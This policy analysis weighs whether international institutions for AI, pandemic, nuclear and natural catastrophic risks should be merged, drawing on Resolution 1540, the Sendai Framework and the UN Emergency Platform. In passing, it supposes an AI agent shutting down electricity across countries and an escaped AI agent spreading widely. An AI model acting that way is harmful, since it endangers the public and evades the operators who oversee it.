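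Their map also shows that a hazard's likelihood has little effect on how much attention it gets. They cite estimates that a super-volcanic eruption happens about once every 17,000 years, and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once every several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have UN-backed warning and planning groups, while no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk and countries do not share a standard alert scale. This difference is partly reasonable, because a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid but nobody can stop an eruption. However, people could prepare for the aftermath of either, and Rhodes and Kemp found that preparation weak for both.

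The section on AI is out of date because it predates the UN's panel and dialogue, the AI institutes and WAICO. But the main finding still holds, since none of these bodies has a mandate to coordinate work across hazards. Climate change gives a reason not to expect too much from a central body. It has a convention, a fund and a scientific panel, yet Rhodes and Kemp judged that these had failed to divert the world from dangerous warming.

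### The case for merging

Different catastrophes can cause the same damage. A nuclear war, a super-eruption and a large asteroid impact could all fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests. Plans for growing food in the cold and sharing it between countries would be useful after any of them, so having three organisations write them separately would be wasteful.

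Hazards can also make each other worse. AI might help someone design a pathogen, and a false alarm from an AI warning system might lead a nuclear-armed government to believe it was under attack. An institution responsible for one hazard may miss such a danger or assume that another institution is responsible for it. But governments can address a particular overlap without creating an institution, as the American and Chinese presidents did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

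One body could also compare risks and direct money to where it would do the most good. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office can fund one of two projects. Better screening of DNA orders would cut the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people from 1% to 0.9%, saving an average of 100,000 lives a year. Better testing of AI models would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 800 million from 0.1% to 0.08%, saving an average of 160,000, so the office would fund the testing. But if the true chance of an AI disaster is ten times lower, and testing reduces it in the same proportion, testing would save only 16,000 lives a year, far fewer than screening.

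Estimates for AI could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a calculation based on them should not settle a budget, but it is useful for identifying which number is most worth investigating. Some of this work already happens nationally. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes a 2022 American law that requires disaster planners to assess these risks, including pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies.

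Finally, an institution with a broad mandate could respond to a hazard nobody had anticipated. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) argues that the worst hazards share ten characteristics, including self-propagation, global reach and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. Governments could prepare for those characteristics without knowing what the next hazard will be. However, these hazards are less alike than the list suggests. A virus can copy itself and a leaked AI model can be copied easily, but a volcano cannot spread to another country this way, so methods for containing one hazard will often be useless against another.

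### The case against merging

A single regulator would have to control things that have little in common. Nuclear inspectors rely on material accounting, which does not suit AI models. It would also prove very little about pathogens, because a biologist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. A merged inspectorate would therefore need three kinds of specialist, who could share administrative resources but little of their work.

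The legal bargains also differ, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five nuclear powers privileges, the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent, and advanced AI is a lawful commercial product. In a single treaty, the leading AI states might demand similar privileges, and countries that have long resented those of the nuclear powers would probably refuse. Membership is a further complication because India and Pakistan belong to the biological convention but not the nuclear treaty, and Israel belongs to neither.

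History offers some evidence that separating hazards makes agreement easier. Diplomats used to negotiate over chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because chemical ones were more contentious. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. If governments had insisted on a joint treaty, the ban on biological weapons might have come 21 years later. However, they reached the earlier agreement by leaving out the inspections that the chemical treaty later included.

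In a merged institution, a dispute over one subject could also disrupt work on the others. When the United States left WHO in January 2026, it remained a member of the IAEA and a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. If one organisation had handled all three subjects, a dispute over pandemics could have ended American support for nuclear inspections. A dispute over AI could do the same. A nuclear crisis might also occupy the institution's leaders for months while work on AI stopped.

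### Which functions to combine

These arguments apply very unevenly to the work an institution might do.

| Function | AI | Biological | Nuclear | Value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | What models can do and whether safeguards work | Which agents could spread and how to treat them | How war would affect climate and harvests | High, for comparing risks and studying overlaps |
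| Standard-setting | Model tests; security of weights | Laboratory safety; screening of DNA orders | Protection of nuclear material | Low, except where hazards overlap |
| Coordination | Many new bodies with few powers | WHO, the weapons convention, animal and plant health agencies | IAEA and arms control treaties | Moderate, if agencies have to answer its questions |
| Inspection and licensing | Chips, data centres and models | Laboratories and living samples | Measured amounts of uranium and plutonium | Very low |
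| Emergency response | Isolating systems and warning their operators | Finding cases and distributing vaccines | Measuring radiation and treating burns | High for food, transport and communications; low for technical work |

Assessment is the easiest function to merge, and a panel on AI-designed pathogens would need virologists and AI specialists to work together even without a merger. Developers and governments might still withhold sensitive test results from a body with nearly 200 member states.

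The first steps in an emergency are much more specialised than the later ones. If an AI agent shut down electricity in several countries, engineers would have to find and isolate the agent. Hospitals would meanwhile need fuel, food and clean water, as they would after an earthquake. A permanent coordinating team could arrange those supplies without understanding the agent.

Governments have divided inspections by type of weapon even under a single mandate. After the 1991 Gulf War, one Security Council resolution ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Council set up a new commission to handle inspections for biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, but gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA.

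### Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540 is the closest thing to a binding rule across hazards. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that had sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires every country to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors, to secure related materials and to control their export. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so no country had to ratify it.

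A committee of the Council's members, with a small group of experts, reviews reports from governments and helps match countries that need assistance with those that can offer it. It cannot inspect laboratories or fine states. The resolution therefore creates a single obligation but leaves implementation to national agencies, which can write different rules for uranium and for viruses.

Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists that someone could use to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a government listed the weights of a specialised model for designing viruses, the resolution would arguably require it to control their export. This argument would be much harder to make for a general-purpose chatbot. The Security Council could remove the doubt by adopting a similar resolution that required governments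 to stop terrorists from using AI to make such weapons. That would cover only part of the danger because, like Resolution 1540, it would be aimed at non-state actors, and the Council's permanent members have shown little interest in restricting themselves.

### The UN's disaster framework

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction oversees the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement for 2015 to 2030 that is meant to cover natural and human-made disasters of every size. Rhodes and Kemp found that, in practice, the office and the framework concentrate on natural hazards below the catastrophic scale. The UN's definitions also exclude armed conflict from the human-made hazards the framework covers, so it does not deal with preventing nuclear war.

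The targets encourage this focus. One is to reduce average deaths from disasters in 2020–2030 compared with 2005–2015. A government can see the effect of building flood defences in its statistics, but it may see no change from helping to prevent a once-in-a-century pandemic.

The office has tried to correct this with the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. The two had compiled a catalogue of 302 hazards. Stauffer and colleagues then used a survey with 254 responses, a literature review and expert consultations to identify ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and international armed conflict. AI was missing from the catalogue, so they added it separately, along with climate change, as something that could create or worsen other hazards.

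The omission suggests that a broad mandate does not guarantee attention to new technology, because the institutions best placed to compile the catalogue meant it to be comprehensive. Stauffer and colleagues noticed the gap, which is a point in favour of having someone look across the whole list. But their work is a briefing note, which no government has to act on.

### The Emergency Platform

In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for responding to many kinds of global crisis, and he set out the details in March 2023. In a crisis that affected many countries and several sectors at once, the secretary-general would have activated agreed procedures to bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies. Possible triggers included a pandemic, the release of a biological agent and a major cyberattack. The platform would not have been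 a permanent organisation and would have closed when the crisis no longer required it.

Some governments worried about letting the secretary-general decide when to activate the platform, and about interference in their internal affairs. Member states did not adopt the platform in the Pact for the Future of September 2024. They instead asked the secretary-general to consider how to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks" within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. They also specified that an armed conflict does not by itself count as such a shock.

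The platform had no inspectors, no power over companies and no standing budget, and it still failed. This suggests that the more ambitious proposals would struggle too, because emergency response is one of the functions that gains most from merging. Governments may have objected mainly to the trigger and might accept a version they activated themselves. But waiting for 193 governments to agree could take days, and an engineered virus or an escaped AI agent might spread widely in that time.

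### Coordination without a merger

International preparation for asteroids shows what specialists can achieve on their own. Two networks set up after UN recommendations in 2013 watch for dangerous objects and plan how to deflect them, and regular exercises test who would do what. According to Sundaram and Mani, the warning network shared information with governments and organised more observations when the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed the network's 1% threshold for action. Those observations had ruled out the danger to Earth by April 2025.

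Cooperation on asteroids is unusually easy because no country owns them or gains by hiding them. A warning network for AI would depend on information from companies and rival governments. It could still copy the asteroid network's use of an agreed threshold, which avoided an argument about whether to act.

Even a single hazard can involve many institutions. The UN's disarmament office has worked with more than a dozen bodies, including WHO, Interpol and the food and animal health agencies, on an informal, non-binding framework for responding to a deliberate biological attack. Sundaram and Mani expect the medical response to a human pandemic caused by such an attack to look much like the response to a natural one. Governments therefore have a good reason to plan for deliberate and natural outbreaks together, whether or not they add AI and nuclear weapons.

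### The four questions

1. Wilson's treaty would give an international body authority over AI developers. The proposed UN office and the panel on global catastrophic risks would have none. Resolution 1540 places duties on states, which could regulate developers to meet them.

2. No all-hazards institution exists, so none has members. Resolution 1540 binds the United States and China, which both voted for it, and both countries endorsed the Sendai Framework.

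3. Wilson's body could bind states and inspect laboratories, while the proposed office and panel could do neither. Resolution 1540 binds states without providing inspectors, and the Sendai Framework is voluntary.

4. No all-hazards institution has produced a rule on AI in the 13 years since Wilson's proposal. Resolution 1540 took about seven months from President Bush's call for it in September 2003, but it has no provision specifically on AI. Guterres's Emergency Platform spent three years under discussion before governments declined to adopt it.
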